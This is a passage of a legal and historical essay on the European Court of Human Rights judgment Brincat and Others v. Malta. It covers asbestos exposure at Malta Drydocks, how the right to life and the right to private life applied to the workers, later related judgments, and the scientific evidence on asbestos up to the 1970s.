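# Brincat and Others v. Malta: what states owe workers exposed to asbestos, and what that means for employees of AI developers

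## Asbestos at Malta Drydocks and the rights the workers relied on

*Case of Brincat and Others v. Malta* is a judgment of the European Court of Human Rights (the Court) about ship-repair workers who handled asbestos for years at a yard that the Maltese state owned. On 24 July 2014, a Chamber of seven judges held unanimously that Malta had failed to protect them. It found that Malta had violated the right to life of one worker, who had died of cancer, and the right to respect for private life of eighteen living workers, one of whom had no disease. Both rights come from the European Convention on Human Rights (the Convention), a treaty that binds the member states of the Council of Europe, which is separate from the European Union.

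The judges had to decide which right covered the harm from asbestos, what the state ought to have known about it, what protection and information it then owed the workers, and what redress remained decades later. These questions also arise with other hazards at work. People who work for AI developers, the companies that train advanced general-purpose AI models, face different hazards, and most have private employers. Drawing a lesson for them from the judgment requires first understanding what happened in Malta.

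### The yard

The naval dockyard was the mainstay of the Maltese economy under British rule. The government took it over in 1968, four years after independence, and ran it as the Malta Drydocks Corporation. The company made a profit between 1975 and 1980 and otherwise depended on heavy state subsidies, according to *Dispute over workers remaining after Malta Shipyards closure* (2010), an article from Eurofound, the European Union's agency for research on working life. Eurofound's *Restructuring of Malta Drydocks and Shipbuilding* (2004) puts the company's accumulated debt at 300 million Maltese lira, or 644 million euros. In November 2003 the government merged the company with a second state yard, Malta Shipbuilding. The merged company, Malta Shipyards, closed in March 2010.

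For 35 years, the state owned the workers' employer, covered its losses and had the power to regulate the yard. The corporation's end also left a gap in the evidence. When the Court asked what the workers had learned about asbestos from their employer, the government replied that the corporation was in liquidation and the people who had run it had retired or died.

Shipbuilders of the period insulated boilers, steam pipes and hot-water pipes with asbestos because it is strong and withstands heat. Ships with asbestos in their structure regularly came into the yard for repair. To reach a machine, workers broke apart its asbestos casing, which released dust and fibres into the air. After repairing the machine, they insulated it again with asbestos from the yard's store-rooms. They did this work on board the ships and in the corporation's workshops.

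Two men who were not among the applicants gave a similar account in the General Workers' Union's *They say that they are grateful for the GWU* (2023). Vince Cachia, who joined as an apprentice in 1964 and stayed for 44 years, recalled that workers had to break up the asbestos before they could open a turbine. Frans Scicluna, who worked there for 42 years, described engine rooms where asbestos covered everything. Both said the workers had not understood the danger. MaltaToday's *Legislation failed to protect workers from asbestos* reports that the yard's health and safety officer, who held the post until 1993, confirmed in a later Maltese lawsuit that asbestos was in wide use.

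The government did not deny that everyone at the yard had some contact with asbestos. It argued that it had not made anyone work on asbestos-laden ships once it knew of the danger, and that those who chose to do so had received an allowance. It also pointed to an operation in the late 1990s to remove asbestos from vessels under repair. But it did not say when the applicants had stopped handling the material, and it could not say what work they had done instead. The Court therefore accepted the workers' account of their working lives.

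The Court did not decide whether dust from the yard had harmed the workers' families. The workers said they had carried it home on their clothes, putting their families at risk too. Most of those relatives had brought no complaint of their own, and the Court would not hear one on their behalf. The one family that had applied, the Attards, had not developed this part of its case enough in the Maltese courts.

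### Three diseases with a long delay

*Asbestos and disease*, a history of the science and the bans that followed, explains that asbestos fibres that reach the lungs resist breakdown and can stay in the body for long periods. Over time, they can cause scarring and inflammation. The resulting illnesses vary considerably in severity, and the severity of each worker's illness later determined which right that worker could rely on.

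Asbestosis is scarring that spreads through the lungs and makes breathing progressively harder. It can be fatal, though it is not a cancer. *A comprehensive multidisciplinary approach for identifying asbestos exposure among underground workers* gives a usual delay of 20 to 30 years before symptoms appear. In *Latency Period Among Asbestosis Cases in South Korea*, Kang and colleagues (2025) found a longer average delay of about 45 years among 1,110 cases in a national register.

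Pleural plaques are patches of thickened tissue on the lining of the lungs. According to *Extensive Bilateral Pleural Plaques*, a case study and review, roughly half of people exposed to asbestos develop them, usually without symptoms. Doctors tend to find them by chance on a scan. Extensive plaques can stop the lungs from expanding fully, leaving the person breathless on exertion and eventually at rest. The Maltese government told the Court it was well known among doctors that plaques do not turn into lung cancer. A person with plaques may still face a higher risk of cancer, because the fibres that caused the plaques can also cause tumours.

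Mesothelioma is a rare cancer of the lining of the lungs or, less often, of the abdomen. About 80 per cent of cases are linked to asbestos, according to *Mesothelioma and Social Security Benefits in Brazil*. Half of patients with the form that begins in the lining of the lungs die within nine months. Britain's workplace-safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, estimates in *Mesothelioma statistics for Great Britain 2025* that the disease typically appears at least 30 years after exposure to asbestos.

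*Clinical investigation of former workers exposed to asbestos*, a study of former asbestos workers monitored by an Italian university hospital, found average delays between exposure and illness of 41 years for asbestosis, 38 for pleural plaques and 39 for mesothelioma. A worker who started in his teens could therefore retire before any illness showed. John Fenech, a fitter who spent 30 years at Malta Drydocks, died of respiratory complications at 78, sixteen years after retiring.

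The World Health Organization estimates that exposure to asbestos at work causes more than 200,000 deaths a year, over 70 per cent of all deaths from work-related cancers. WHO's *Asbestos* (2024) bases this figure on estimates for 2016. In 2014 the Court quoted an older WHO figure of 107,000. The two figures come from different rounds of estimates, so the difference is not evidence that deaths have doubled.

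The judgment gives no complete count of asbestos deaths among the yard's workers. The government told the Court that it knew of only two, those of Paul Pellicano and Mr Attard. That is hard to reconcile with its own pleadings, which cited the case of a yard worker's widow who had won damages after her husband died of mesothelioma. Salvatore Formosa, a fitter, also died of mesothelioma, in 1978, according to MaltaToday's *Shipyard asbestos compensation claimants lose civil case*. Andrew Psaila, a pipe worker for nearly 30 years, died of it in 1988 at the age of 60, according to the same newspaper's *Heirs of dockyard asbestos victim awarded €30,000 in moral damages*. By October 2021 the government had received about 300 applications for compensation over asbestos at the dockyard, 200 of them on behalf of people who had died, according to The Malta Independent's *Former dockyard workers who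 were exposed to asbestos receive financial compensation* (2021). An application does not prove that asbestos caused the death, but the number gives some idea of how many workers may have been affected.

### The Pellicano judgment

The first public information about fatal asbestos disease at the yard seems to have come from a lawsuit. Paul Pellicano had worked there for decades when he died in 1979. Mary Pellicano sued over his death in 1980, and the Commercial Court in Malta held the corporation responsible on 30 August 1989. In June 1990 the court awarded damages for the actual losses and lost earnings caused by the death.

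Experts appointed by the Commercial Court examined the working conditions. Pellicano had worked at the yard when it still used blue asbestos. The only precaution had been a mask, which the experts considered inadequate, and the ventilation system was old and ineffective. The experts concluded that the yard had taken some precautions but had paid too little attention to existing scientific knowledge, and the court agreed.

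The Pellicano ruling was public, but nobody took steps to publicise it. The yard responded by assuring employees that adequate ventilation and fabric masks would protect them. A quarter of a century later, the European Court of Human Rights treated the ruling as one of the signs that the authorities should have known of the danger in the 1970s.

The dates and diagnoses here follow the final judgment, which differs in places from the Court's earlier summary of the workers' case, written before the government had replied. That summary, *Brincat and Others v. Malta and 4 other applications* (2012), gives the dead man's name as Joseph Pellicano and the cause of death as mesothelioma. The judgment corrects the first name to Paul and gives the cause as asbestosis. The summary also dates Mr Attard's death to 2009, while the judgment dates it to 2006.

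### The twenty-one applicants

Twenty-one Maltese nationals lodged five applications with the Court on 23 September 2011. Eighteen of them had worked full-time at the yard, from the 1950s or 1960s until about 2000, and were aged 64 to 82 when the Court gave judgment. The Maltese courts had already dismissed the applicants' claims because they had not first brought an ordinary action for damages.

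The workers had medical tests after several colleagues died, and repeated them in 2012 for the Strasbourg proceedings. The judges concluded from the results that seventeen of the eighteen had breathing problems and pleural plaques. Some also had scarring of the lungs consistent with asbestosis. Most of the applicants did not smoke, which matters because smoking can also damage the lungs. None of them had mesothelioma at that point.

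The health of the eighteen varied widely. John Mary Abela had spent years confined to bed and could breathe only with oxygen cylinders. Francis John Dyer's tests showed no sign of asbestos-related disease, although he had worked in the same yard and ran the same risk of falling ill later.

The other three applicants were the widow and two children of Mr Attard. He started at the yard in 1959, aged about fifteen at most, and left in 1974 for a managerial job at the Malta Trade Fair Corporation, where he had no contact with asbestos. He died of mesothelioma in 2006, aged 61, 32 years after leaving the yard. Both children were born after he left. The government objected that his medical certificate described asbestos only as the likely cause. The Court answered that he had worked with asbestos for more than a decade, and that nobody had identified another place where he might have inhaled it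 or another factor that could explain the disease.

### What Articles 2 and 8 ask of a state

Article 2 of the Convention begins, "Everyone's right to life shall be protected by law." The rest of the Article forbids intentional killing and lists narrow exceptions, such as force absolutely necessary to defend someone from violence. Article 8 gives everyone a right to respect for "his private and family life, his home and his correspondence". A public authority may interfere with that right only if the law allows it and the interference is necessary in a democratic society for certain purposes, such as protecting health.

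Most of this wording deals with things a state does to people, such as shooting a suspect or opening someone's letters. The Maltese workers complained instead that the state had left them exposed to a danger it knew about or should have known about. They also relied on Article 3, which forbids inhuman or degrading treatment. The Court held that the living workers' conditions had caused difficulty and discomfort but did not reach that level. It also held that Mr Attard's family could not take over such a personal complaint.

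The Court judges a state's failure to act by its positive obligations, which are duties to take action to protect rights, as opposed to the duty not to violate them. The first sentence of Article 2 requires the law to protect life, so a state can breach the Article by leaving a deadly danger unregulated, even if none of its officials has killed anyone. The state's primary duty under Article 2 is to set up laws and an administration that effectively deter threats to life. Article 8 requires a state to take reasonable and appropriate measures to secure respect for private life, and the Court has extended this duty to giving people access to the information they need to judge risks to their own health. For dangerous activities, the two Articles require the same practical measures, so the Court examined the merits of the Attard family's case and the living workers' cases together.

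A positive obligation does not make the state liable for every accident. In *Brincat* the Court asked whether the government knew or ought to have known of the danger at the time, and it could look back only to 23 January 1967, when the Convention came into force for Malta. A state that knows enough to be under a duty still has a "margin of appreciation", the freedom to choose how it meets that duty. If it neglects one measure in its own law, it may still comply by other means. The Court also considers that governments have limited money and must set priorities, and it does not demand the impossible. Malta relied heavily on these limits and argued that its legislation and the masks had been enough by the standards of the day. The Court answered that the margin of appreciation could not excuse doing so little about such a serious threat.

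The rules for dangerous activities come from *Case of Öneryıldız v. Turkey* (2004), decided by the European Court of Human Rights' seventeen-judge Grand Chamber. On 28 April 1993 methane exploded at a municipal rubbish tip in Istanbul, and the refuse buried about ten slum dwellings and killed 39 people, including nine of the applicant's relatives. An expert report had warned of such an explosion two years earlier. Turkey objected that if Article 2 covered accidents of this kind, merely living near an airport or a nuclear power station might count as a violation. The Grand Chamber answered that Article 2 applies to any activity, public or private, that may put life at stake, and especially to industrial activities that are dangerous by nature. The likelihood of the harm and who caused it matter in deciding whether the state is responsible, not whether Article 2 applies. States must regulate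 the licensing, setting up, operation, security and supervision of dangerous activities with rules suited to the particular hazard, and must oblige everyone concerned to take practical measures to protect the people at risk. The rules must also provide a procedure for finding faults and errors, and the Grand Chamber put particular emphasis on the public's right to information. It acknowledged Turkey's margin of appreciation, meaning its discretion in choosing how to meet its obligations, but found that a gas-extraction system, installed in time, could have been effective without an excessive drain on public money.

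The people killed in Istanbul lived near the tip and died in a single event after a specific warning, whereas the Maltese applicants were employees who had breathed in asbestos over decades. The Court said in one sentence that the same obligations may apply to asbestos at a workplace which a public corporation ran and the government owned and controlled. It did not explain how much of the result depended on that ownership. The principle it had just repeated also covers private activities, which suggests that Article 2 would have applied to a private yard too. But if the employer had been private, the government would have been answerable only as regulator. In Malta, the judges could also take into account what it had done, or failed to do, as the workers' employer.

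## Why the death fell under Article 2 and the living workers' claims under Article 8

All the applicants in *Brincat and Others v. Malta* (2014) relied on both Article 2 and Article 8, but the European Court of Human Rights decided that only the Attard family could use Article 2 (paragraphs 79 to 90).

Asbestos kills slowly, so most people who go to court over it are still alive and do not yet know how their health will turn out. The Court's later judgments are mixed on whether such a person can invoke the right to life.

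### When a living person can rely on the right to life

The Court recalled that it had applied Article 2 to living applicants who had faced a serious risk of death, as well as to deaths. Some had survived external dangers. In *Osman v. the United Kingdom* (1998), a teacher had shot and wounded a former pupil and killed the pupil's father. In *Budayeva and Others v. Russia* (2008), the applicants had survived a mudslide.

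The Court also listed earlier complaints from seriously ill people, who had hepatitis C, HIV, leukaemia, terminal cancer or amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, a fatal disease of the nerves that control the muscles. Some of them were dying, and others had illnesses that might kill them.

The Maltese workers could therefore argue that their illnesses threatened their lives, or that years of breathing asbestos had put their lives at serious risk regardless of their current health. The Court addressed the argument about illness but said very little about the one about exposure.

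### Proof that asbestos had killed Mr Attard

Mr Attard had died of mesothelioma, so the only dispute was about what had caused the disease. The government objected to the cautious wording of the medical certificates and said that X-rays cannot detect asbestos fibres in the lungs. It argued that everyone breathes in some asbestos, because air, water and soil contain low levels of it, and that a person's risk also depends on the amount and length of exposure, the type of fibre, smoking and earlier lung disease. It added that mesothelioma is rare even among people exposed to asbestos.

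These points could all be correct without weakening the family's case much. Mesothelioma is rare among exposed workers, but the judges had to decide how likely it was that asbestos had caused the disease in a man who already had it. Since most cases of mesothelioma are linked to asbestos, the diagnosis was itself strong evidence of the cause.

The European Court of Human Rights relied on the known association between this rare cancer and asbestos, his undisputed exposure, and the lack of any other proven cause. The last point meant that once the family had established the diagnosis and the exposure, they did not have to rule out every other explanation. The Court set no minimum probability and asked for no count of fibres in lung tissue.

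Few illnesses can be traced to their cause as clearly as mesothelioma. Epidemiologists often estimate the share of cases among exposed people that is attributable to the exposure as (RR − 1) / RR, where RR, the relative risk, is the rate of illness among exposed people divided by the rate among similar unexposed people. If an exposure raises the rate of a common illness by half, RR is 1.5 and the share is one in three, so any one exposed patient's illness probably has another cause. If it raises the rate tenfold, the share is nine in ten. The Court made no such calculation, but the formula shows why its reasoning suits mesothelioma better than an illness with many common causes.

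Mr Attard had started at the yard eight years before the Convention came into force for Malta in 1967, so roughly half of his exposure fell outside the Court's jurisdiction. The Court did not ask whether he had inhaled the harmful fibres before or after 1967, and probably no doctor could have told. In effect, it was enough that he had continued to breathe in asbestos after that date.

### The seventeen workers with damaged lungs

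The Court held that Article 2 did not apply to the seventeen workers with breathing problems and pleural plaques, because their conditions were not an "inevitable precursor" of mesothelioma and were not life-threatening in themselves. It rejected this part of their complaint as incompatible *ratione personae*, which here means that they could not claim to be victims of a breach of the right to life.

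The point about precursors addresses only part of the workers' case, because a worker with plaques may still develop mesothelioma even if the plaques themselves do not turn into cancer. The Court had accepted this earlier in the judgment, when it described the men as prone to that disease.

Requiring death to be inevitable is also stricter than the principle the Court had just stated, which required a serious risk of death. Nobody in *Osman* or *Budayeva* had been certain to die. The Court did not explain why workers it considered prone to a deadly cancer had to show more than a serious risk.

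The Court's view that none of the illnesses was life-threatening is hardest to accept in the case of John Mary Abela, who was bedridden and depended on oxygen. Some of the men had scarring consistent with asbestosis, the disease that had killed Paul Pellicano. But the tests found no fluid around the lungs and no nodules in them, and the men's hearts were normal. The judges may have thought this ruled out any immediate danger, but they did not say so, and they did not consider Mr Abela separately in their reasoning on Article 2.

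The exclusion also depended on the men's health at the time. The Court said that doctors had not diagnosed them with mesothelioma "to date". If one of the seventeen had later developed it, the reason for keeping him outside Article 2 would no longer have applied.

The living workers could rely on Article 8 because the Court had long applied it to environmental harm that does not threaten life. In *López Ostra v. Spain* (1994), a case about fumes from a waste-treatment plant near a family's home, the Court held that severe pollution can affect private and family life without seriously endangering health. The damage to the Maltese workers' lungs easily met that standard.

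### Mr Dyer, who was not ill

Sychenko (2014), *Occupational Health in the Jurisprudence of the European Court of Human Rights*, an early comment on the judgment, tied the breach of the right to life to the death of an employee from asbestos. Article 2 also protects living people whose lives are in serious danger, and Article 8 can protect workers who are not ill. Francis John Dyer won his claim under Article 8 although he had no asbestos-related disease.

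The Court did not separately explain why Article 8 covered Mr Dyer. It applied the Article to all the "remaining applicants". The best clue to its reasoning is in its discussion of the Maltese courts, where it said that he was unaffected so far but at risk of suffering the same fate as the others.

The precedent the Court cited for applying Article 8 is another clue. *Roche v. the United Kingdom* (2005) concerned a former soldier who had taken part in British tests of mustard gas and nerve gas in the early 1960s and wanted records showing what risks he had run. The Grand Chamber held that Article 8 applied because such information could calm a person's fears or help him assess the danger. It did not first require proof that the gas had made him ill.

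On this reading, Malta breached Mr Dyer's rights while he was still working at the yard, by leaving him unprotected and uninformed. The breach did not depend on his becoming ill, though illness would have made the consequences worse. This is an inference from the result and the precedents, since the Court did not state it explicitly.

Mr Dyer's good health limited his legal options in Malta. The Maltese Civil Code compensates actual loss, expenses, lost wages and lost future earnings from permanent incapacity, and a healthy man had little to claim under any of these. The Court remarked that his only option was probably constitutional redress proceedings, in which a judge can find a breach of fundamental rights and award any kind of damages.

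His success does not mean that any worker who fears a hazard has a claim, because he had spent a career among large amounts of a known carcinogen and all seventeen colleagues who applied with him had damaged lungs. The Court did not say how much less exposure would have been enough.

### What difference the split made

Malta owed the same protective measures at the yard under either Article, but the choice of Article affected what the state had to do after the harm. Only the Attards could invoke the Article 2 duty to investigate, which requires an effective official inquiry into certain deaths, and their complaint under it failed because they had not asked the authorities for an inquiry. A failure to investigate can breach Article 2 by itself. In March 2025 the Court found that Italy had breached Article 2 by failing to investigate effectively a work-related death allegedly caused by toxic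 substances, according to the University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *Judgments of the European Court of Human Rights regarding Italy*.

The Articles also differ in what national courts must offer. Compensation for non-pecuniary damage (suffering and other loss without a market price) should in principle be available after a breach of Article 2, but under Article 8 the Court requires it only "in appropriate cases". This made no difference in *Brincat*, because the Court thought the Article 8 claims were so closely connected to those under Article 2 that the workers should also be able to seek such compensation.

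The Article did not determine the size of the awards either; how badly each person had suffered seems to have counted for more. The three Attards shared 30,000 euros under Article 2, or 10,000 each if divided equally. Under Article 8, Mr Abela received 12,000 euros, most of the other workers 9,000 each and Mr Dyer 1,000.

### Why the claims under Article 3 failed

Ill-treatment must reach a minimum level of severity before Article 3 applies, and the living workers' conditions fell short of it. The judges acknowledged that Mr Abela's condition was more severe but came to the same conclusion about him. They relied on *López Ostra*, where the Court had found that very difficult living conditions beside a waste treatment plant did not amount to degrading treatment.

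In the Attards' case, the Court was willing to assume that the suffering had been severe enough, but it found no general interest or strong moral interest that would justify letting Mr Attard's heirs pursue such a personal complaint. Under Article 2, by contrast, close relatives may bring a claim over a death for which the state may be responsible.

A similar claim would probably face a further obstacle today. In *Nicolae Virgiliu Tănase v. Romania* (2019), a road accident case, the Grand Chamber held that injuries from chance or negligence do not result from "treatment" under Article 3. Workers would have to show that the state's conduct went beyond negligence.

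### Why the claims about dust carried home failed

The complaint about dust on the workers' clothes concerned a real danger, but the Court rejected it on procedural grounds before considering any evidence. Most of the relatives had not applied, and the Attards had not developed the point sufficiently in Malta or in Strasbourg. The two Attard children would have had a difficult claim anyway, since both were born after their father left the yard.

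The Convention can still cover household exposure. In the same passage, the Court repeated that severe pollution can breach Article 8 by preventing people from enjoying their homes, even if it does not seriously endanger their health. A wife who had washed dusty overalls for years could rely on that principle if she brought her own case and first argued the point in the national courts.

The European Court of Human Rights has kept to the rule that victims must apply for themselves. In *Cannavacciuolo and Others v. Italy* (2025), a judgment about illegal waste dumping, it refused by six votes to one to let five associations represent their members. It had allowed an association to do this in a climate case the year before, but limited the exception to climate change. Judge Frédéric Krenc voted with the majority but questioned whether such a sharp distinction between climate and other environmental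 harm was artificial. The Court would probably also refuse to let a trade union sue on behalf of workers exposed to a toxic substance.

### How the test for survivors changed after *Brincat*

*Tănase*, brought by a driver gravely injured in a collision, gave the Court a fuller test for people who survive an accident or a dangerous activity. The Grand Chamber asked whether the activity by its nature put his life at real and imminent risk, and whether his injuries appeared life-threatening when they occurred. The Court weighs these factors together. Even a person with no injuries may be able to rely on Article 2 if the activity is dangerous enough by nature, but the injuries matter more when it is less dangerous. Infection with a potentially fatal disease may also count.

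Driving is a regulated, everyday activity, so whether Article 2 applied in *Tănase* depended on how serious the injuries were. The Court found them serious enough, but held that Romania had not breached the article.

For the Maltese workers, this test would shift attention from the diagnosis to the work. Breaking up asbestos insulation without proper protection is much easier to describe as dangerous by nature than driving a car. Imminence is harder to show, because mesothelioma usually appears decades after exposure.

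*Tănase* also shows that a claimant who cannot rely on Article 2 may fail under Article 8 too. The Grand Chamber held that Article 8 did not cover the driver's injuries, partly because he had chosen to take part in a public activity and traffic rules kept its risks low. A government might argue that workers likewise choose their jobs. That argument would not have helped Malta, because the Court found that its asbestos rules were inadequate or missing for most of the men's careers.

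The Grand Chamber later considered imminence in *Verein KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz and Others v. Switzerland* (2024), brought by an association of older women and four individuals who said that Swiss climate policy was too weak. It found a breach of Article 8 and did not decide whether Article 2 applied, but it explained what a "real and imminent" risk means. A risk is real if there is a serious, genuine and sufficiently ascertainable threat to life, and imminent if that threat is close to the person physically and in time. This definition does not require death to be inevitable, so it is easier to satisfy than the test the Court had applied to the seventeen workers.

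### Italian residents who did not have to prove illness

*Cannavacciuolo* applied this definition to people who had lived with pollution for years. For decades, criminal groups, businesses and individuals had illegally dumped, buried and burned waste in an area near Naples that became known as the Terra dei Fuochi, or "Land of Fires". The government listed 90 affected municipalities, with about 2.9 million inhabitants. The authorities had known about the dumping since at least the early 1990s, and a parliamentary commission had reported rising cancer rates in 1996.

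Italy argued that no scientific proof connected the pollution to any particular applicant's disease, and asked the European Court of Human Rights to consider the case only under Article 8. The Court unanimously found a breach of Article 2. It accepted that the risk to life was serious, genuine and ascertainable. The risk was also imminent, because the applicants had lived for a long time in listed municipalities where the pollution had been "ongoing, omnipresent and unavoidable" and had not ended when they applied. The applicants did not have to prove that a particular substance had caused a particular illness.

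The Court also relied on what it described as a precautionary approach. One of the state's main duties was to find out how dangerous the pollution was. If scientific uncertainty about each person's health could cancel the duty to protect, a state could benefit from its own failure to investigate.

Of the seven applicants who won, four had cancer and two had respiratory problems similar to those of the seventeen Maltese workers. The judgment listed no illness for the seventh, Mario Cannavacciuolo, although tests in 2007 had found dioxin, a toxic chemical, in his body. His position was close to Mr Dyer's.

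The applicants no longer had to prove what had made them ill, but they still had to prove exposure by showing that they had lived in the danger zone. The Court was strict about this. A woman with breast cancer lost because her town was not on the official list, even though listed municipalities surrounded it.

### What *Cannavacciuolo* says about *Brincat*

The Italian judgment cites *Brincat* several times, mostly for general principles, but treats the Maltese case as different on the choice between the two Articles. *Brincat* involved one substance from a clearly identifiable source, whereas in Campania many pollutants from many sources reached people in different ways, and the dumping took place outside any legal regulation.

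When the Court said that the Italian applicants did not need to prove the cause of an illness, it contrasted their case with paragraph 83 of *Brincat*, which concerns the cause of Mr Attard's death. The Court had excluded the seventeen workers from Article 2 in paragraph 84, which it did not discuss when deciding whether Article 2 applied to the Italian applicants. It therefore neither approved nor abandoned the requirement of an inevitable precursor or a life-threatening condition.

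Neither of the two separate opinions fills the gap. Judge Krenc confirmed that residents of the listed municipalities did not have to show individually that the pollution had given them a life-threatening disease, but he did not mention *Brincat*. Judge Georgios Serghides cited *Brincat* only in a footnote about access to environmental information. He also quoted the legal scholar Natalia Kobylarz, who wrote that Article 2 requires a death or "a life-threatening situation, including a lethal illness". He did not discuss how that requirement fitted with the success of an applicant who had no listed illness.

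An analysis on the law blog Strasbourg Observers argued that the judgment brought into Article 2 the standards on causation and diligence that the Court had developed in environmental cases under Article 8. A comment on Verfassungsblog (2025), another law blog, called the judgment a turning point. It gave *Brincat* as an example of the earlier environmental cases, in which the Court had applied the right to life where the link between the hazard and a death was obvious.

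Just over three months later, the Court decided another Italian pollution case, *L.F. and Others v. Italy* (2025), under Article 8. The applicants lived within six kilometres of a foundry, and the Court accepted that its pollution had made them more vulnerable to illness. Five of the seven judges had also sat in *Cannavacciuolo*, so a change of judges is unlikely to explain the difference. The decision shows that the Court had not begun to treat every long exposure to industrial pollution as a right-to-life case, though it does not prove that a claim under Article 2 would have failed.

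### Whether the eighteen would now come under Article 2

The workers would have strong evidence, because nobody could seriously deny that they had handled asbestos, and the Court accepted that it had damaged the seventeen men's lungs. The residents of Campania could not show such a link for their own illnesses. It would be odd if Article 2 protected people with weaker evidence of causation but not people with stronger evidence. The wording of the test has also changed in the workers' favour, from an inevitable precursor of cancer to a serious and ascertainable threat to life.

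The strongest objection is that the living workers' exposure had ended. They stopped working at the yard around 2000 and applied to the Court in 2011. All seven successful applicants in *Cannavacciuolo* still lived in the polluted area, and the Court relied on this when it called the risk imminent. Two applicants with lymphoma who had moved away lost because they applied too late, so the judgment does not settle how Article 2 applies to people whose exposure has ended.

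The workers could reply that they were still in danger after their exposure ended, because the fibres in their bodies could still cause mesothelioma. This is a good medical argument, but the Court has described imminence as closeness in time, and a cancer that may appear in twenty years, or never, does not fit that description well.

*L.F.* is a further difficulty because the foundry in that case, like the dockyard and unlike the Terra dei Fuochi, was a single, identifiable source of harm. The Court may have relaxed the requirement to prove illness in *Cannavacciuolo* mainly because nobody could separate the effects of so many illegal sources of pollution. If so, the change would not help workers who can identify the substance and the place of exposure.

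A worker who applied today while still breaking up asbestos without protection would have a good claim under Article 2. His exposure would be continuing and hard to avoid, like that of the residents of Campania, and asbestos is a proven carcinogen. The eighteen former workers' claims would be less certain. Mr Abela would have the best chance, because doctors might be able to show that his breathing problems threatened his life. Mr Dyer would need the Court to accept that fibres he may have inhaled years earlier are still an imminent danger, and neither *Brincat* nor *Cannavacciuolo* settles that question.

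## How the Court decided that Malta ought to have known

Malta's duty to protect the workers began only when it knew, or ought to have known, that asbestos was dangerous. Malta told the European Court of Human Rights that it had passed protective laws as soon as it became aware of the danger, the first in 1987. The judges treated this as an implicit admission that the government knew by about then. But Mr Attard had left the yard in 1974, so if the duty had begun in 1987, his family's claim, the only one under the right to life, would have failed. The living workers could still have won, because they stayed until about 2000.

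Malta also argued that the dangers became prominent internationally only in the late 1970s. That was still too late to protect Mr Attard. But the date was a problem for the government in the other workers' cases, because Malta's first law on asbestos came most of a decade later.

The Court concluded that Malta knew or ought to have known of the danger "at least as from the early 1970s". It did not decide whether Malta should already have known in 1967, when the Convention took effect there, because the case did not require it. In Mr Attard's case, the judges later counted four years in which Malta had done nothing, which puts the start of the duty at about 1970, when he had already worked at the yard for eleven years.

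Four years of exposure could still have been enough to cause disease. David Gee and Morris Greenberg's chapter on asbestos in the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* explains that most cases of asbestosis and lung cancer seemed to need ten or more years of exposure, but a few months seemed enough for mesothelioma. The Court did not discuss this.

### What researchers had found by 1974

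The Court relied heavily on published research but did not name any of the papers or describe their results. Whether its conclusion was fair to Malta depends on what those papers contained.

The first warnings were weak evidence. Lucy Deane, one of Britain's first women factory inspectors, reported in 1898 that asbestos dust injured workers' lungs. In 1906 a London doctor, Montague Murray, told a government inquiry about a patient who said he was the only survivor of ten people in his workroom. Gee and Greenberg write that nobody checked the story, and the inquiry did not recognise asbestos as a cause of industrial disease. British factory officials looked again in 1912 and 1917 and found too little evidence to justify further action. But by 1918, insurers in the United States and Canada were refusing to cover asbestos workers.

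Systematic evidence came in 1930 with Merewether and Price's *Report on Effects of Asbestos Dust on the Lungs and Dust Suppression*, which described an inquiry for the British government into factories that handled pure or nearly pure asbestos. Merewether, a doctor, examined 363 workers and found definite scarring of the lungs in 95 of them, or 26.2 per cent. None of the 89 people employed for less than five years had it, but 17 of the 21 who had worked for twenty years or more did.

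The sample included a large share of long-serving workers by design, so its figure was too high for the industry as a whole. Merewether and Price corrected for this and estimated that somewhat fewer than one in eight workers in these processes had the disease. But nearly everyone Merewether examined was still at work, so the survey missed people who had already left because of illness. The scarring took longer to develop where there was less dust, and the two inspectors concluded that suppressing the dust would first delay the disease and eventually almost eliminate it.

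Most of these workers were in textile factories, but the report also warned of the danger in shipbuilding and insulation work, as David Ozonoff notes in a blog post on the history of asbestos. The report was easy to obtain, since the British government's printer sold it through any bookseller for one shilling and threepence.

Doctors reported lung cancer in people with asbestosis during the 1930s, and Germany made the combination a compensable disease in 1943, according to the review *Asbestos, Smoking and Lung Cancer*. The link received little attention elsewhere until Doll (1955) measured it in *Mortality from Lung Cancer in Asbestos Workers*. Doll followed 113 men who had worked for at least twenty years in places where they were likely to breathe asbestos, and compared their deaths with the rates for all men. Thirty-nine had died, against an expected 15.4. Eleven had died of lung cancer,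 nearly fourteen times the expected 0.8.

Five years later, *Diffuse Pleural Mesothelioma and Asbestos Exposure in the North Western Cape Province* (Wagner, Sleggs and Marchand, 1960) linked asbestos to mesothelioma, the disease that killed Mr Attard. It described 33 patients in South Africa, all but one of whom had probably been exposed to blue asbestos. They included housewives, farmers, an insurance agent and an accountant, and the doctors found the connection only when they traced where each person had lived and worked, often as far back as childhood. The tumour was otherwise so rare that pathologists in Johannesburg had found no other case among 10,000 lungs examined over five years.

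One of the 33 had done almost the same work as the men at Malta Drydocks. He was a boiler-maker and fitter who had insulated pipes and boilers in a factory between the ages of 21 and 26. He told the doctors that stripping old asbestos from pipes made the air very dusty and set him coughing. He then spent about six years in a similar job with less dust, and had not touched asbestos for some twenty years when he fell ill at about 50. The factory had used only blue asbestos, a type that Malta Drydocks also used while Paul Pellicano worked there.

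Wagner and colleagues called their paper preliminary, and its cases came from a single mining region, which left room for doubt. Two later studies removed much of that doubt. In the United States, Irving Selikoff used trade union records to study insulation workers, who installed asbestos products rather than manufactured them. According to Gee and Greenberg, 339 of the 392 workers with at least twenty years' exposure had asbestosis, the lung cancer rate was seven times normal, and several had mesothelioma. In London, Muriel Newhouse and Hilda Thompson examined the hospital records of 76 mesothelioma patients and found that more than half had worked with asbestos or lived with someone who did. Selikoff and Newhouse presented their findings at a conference in New York in October 1964. By then most experts accepted that asbestos caused mesothelioma.

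Some research suggested that work with asbestos could be safe. During the Second World War, American investigators examined workers at four naval yards and found three cases of asbestosis among those who covered pipes. They concluded that covering pipes was safe as long as the dust stayed below a recommended limit. *Toward an Asbestos Ban in the United States*, a history of the American debate, points out that the great majority of the workers had less than five years' exposure. Merewether had found no definite case of asbestosis in workers with so little exposure, only possible early signs in a few, so the American study was unlikely to detect a disease that takes longer to develop.

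Some British publications were reassuring too. A study published in 1965 suggested that dust controls might have completely removed the danger to life in the regulated parts of one asbestos factory. Gee and Greenberg report that two years later *The Lancet*, a leading medical journal, called it "ludicrous" to ban asbestos in all circumstances and argued that the material could save more lives than it endangered.

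None of this was evidence that workers could safely break up asbestos insulation in an engine room with only a flimsy mask. The American yards and the British factory had dust limits or ventilation, and *The Lancet* was arguing against a complete ban. By the late 1960s the serious disagreement was about how much controls could reduce the danger and whether asbestos was worth the remaining risk.

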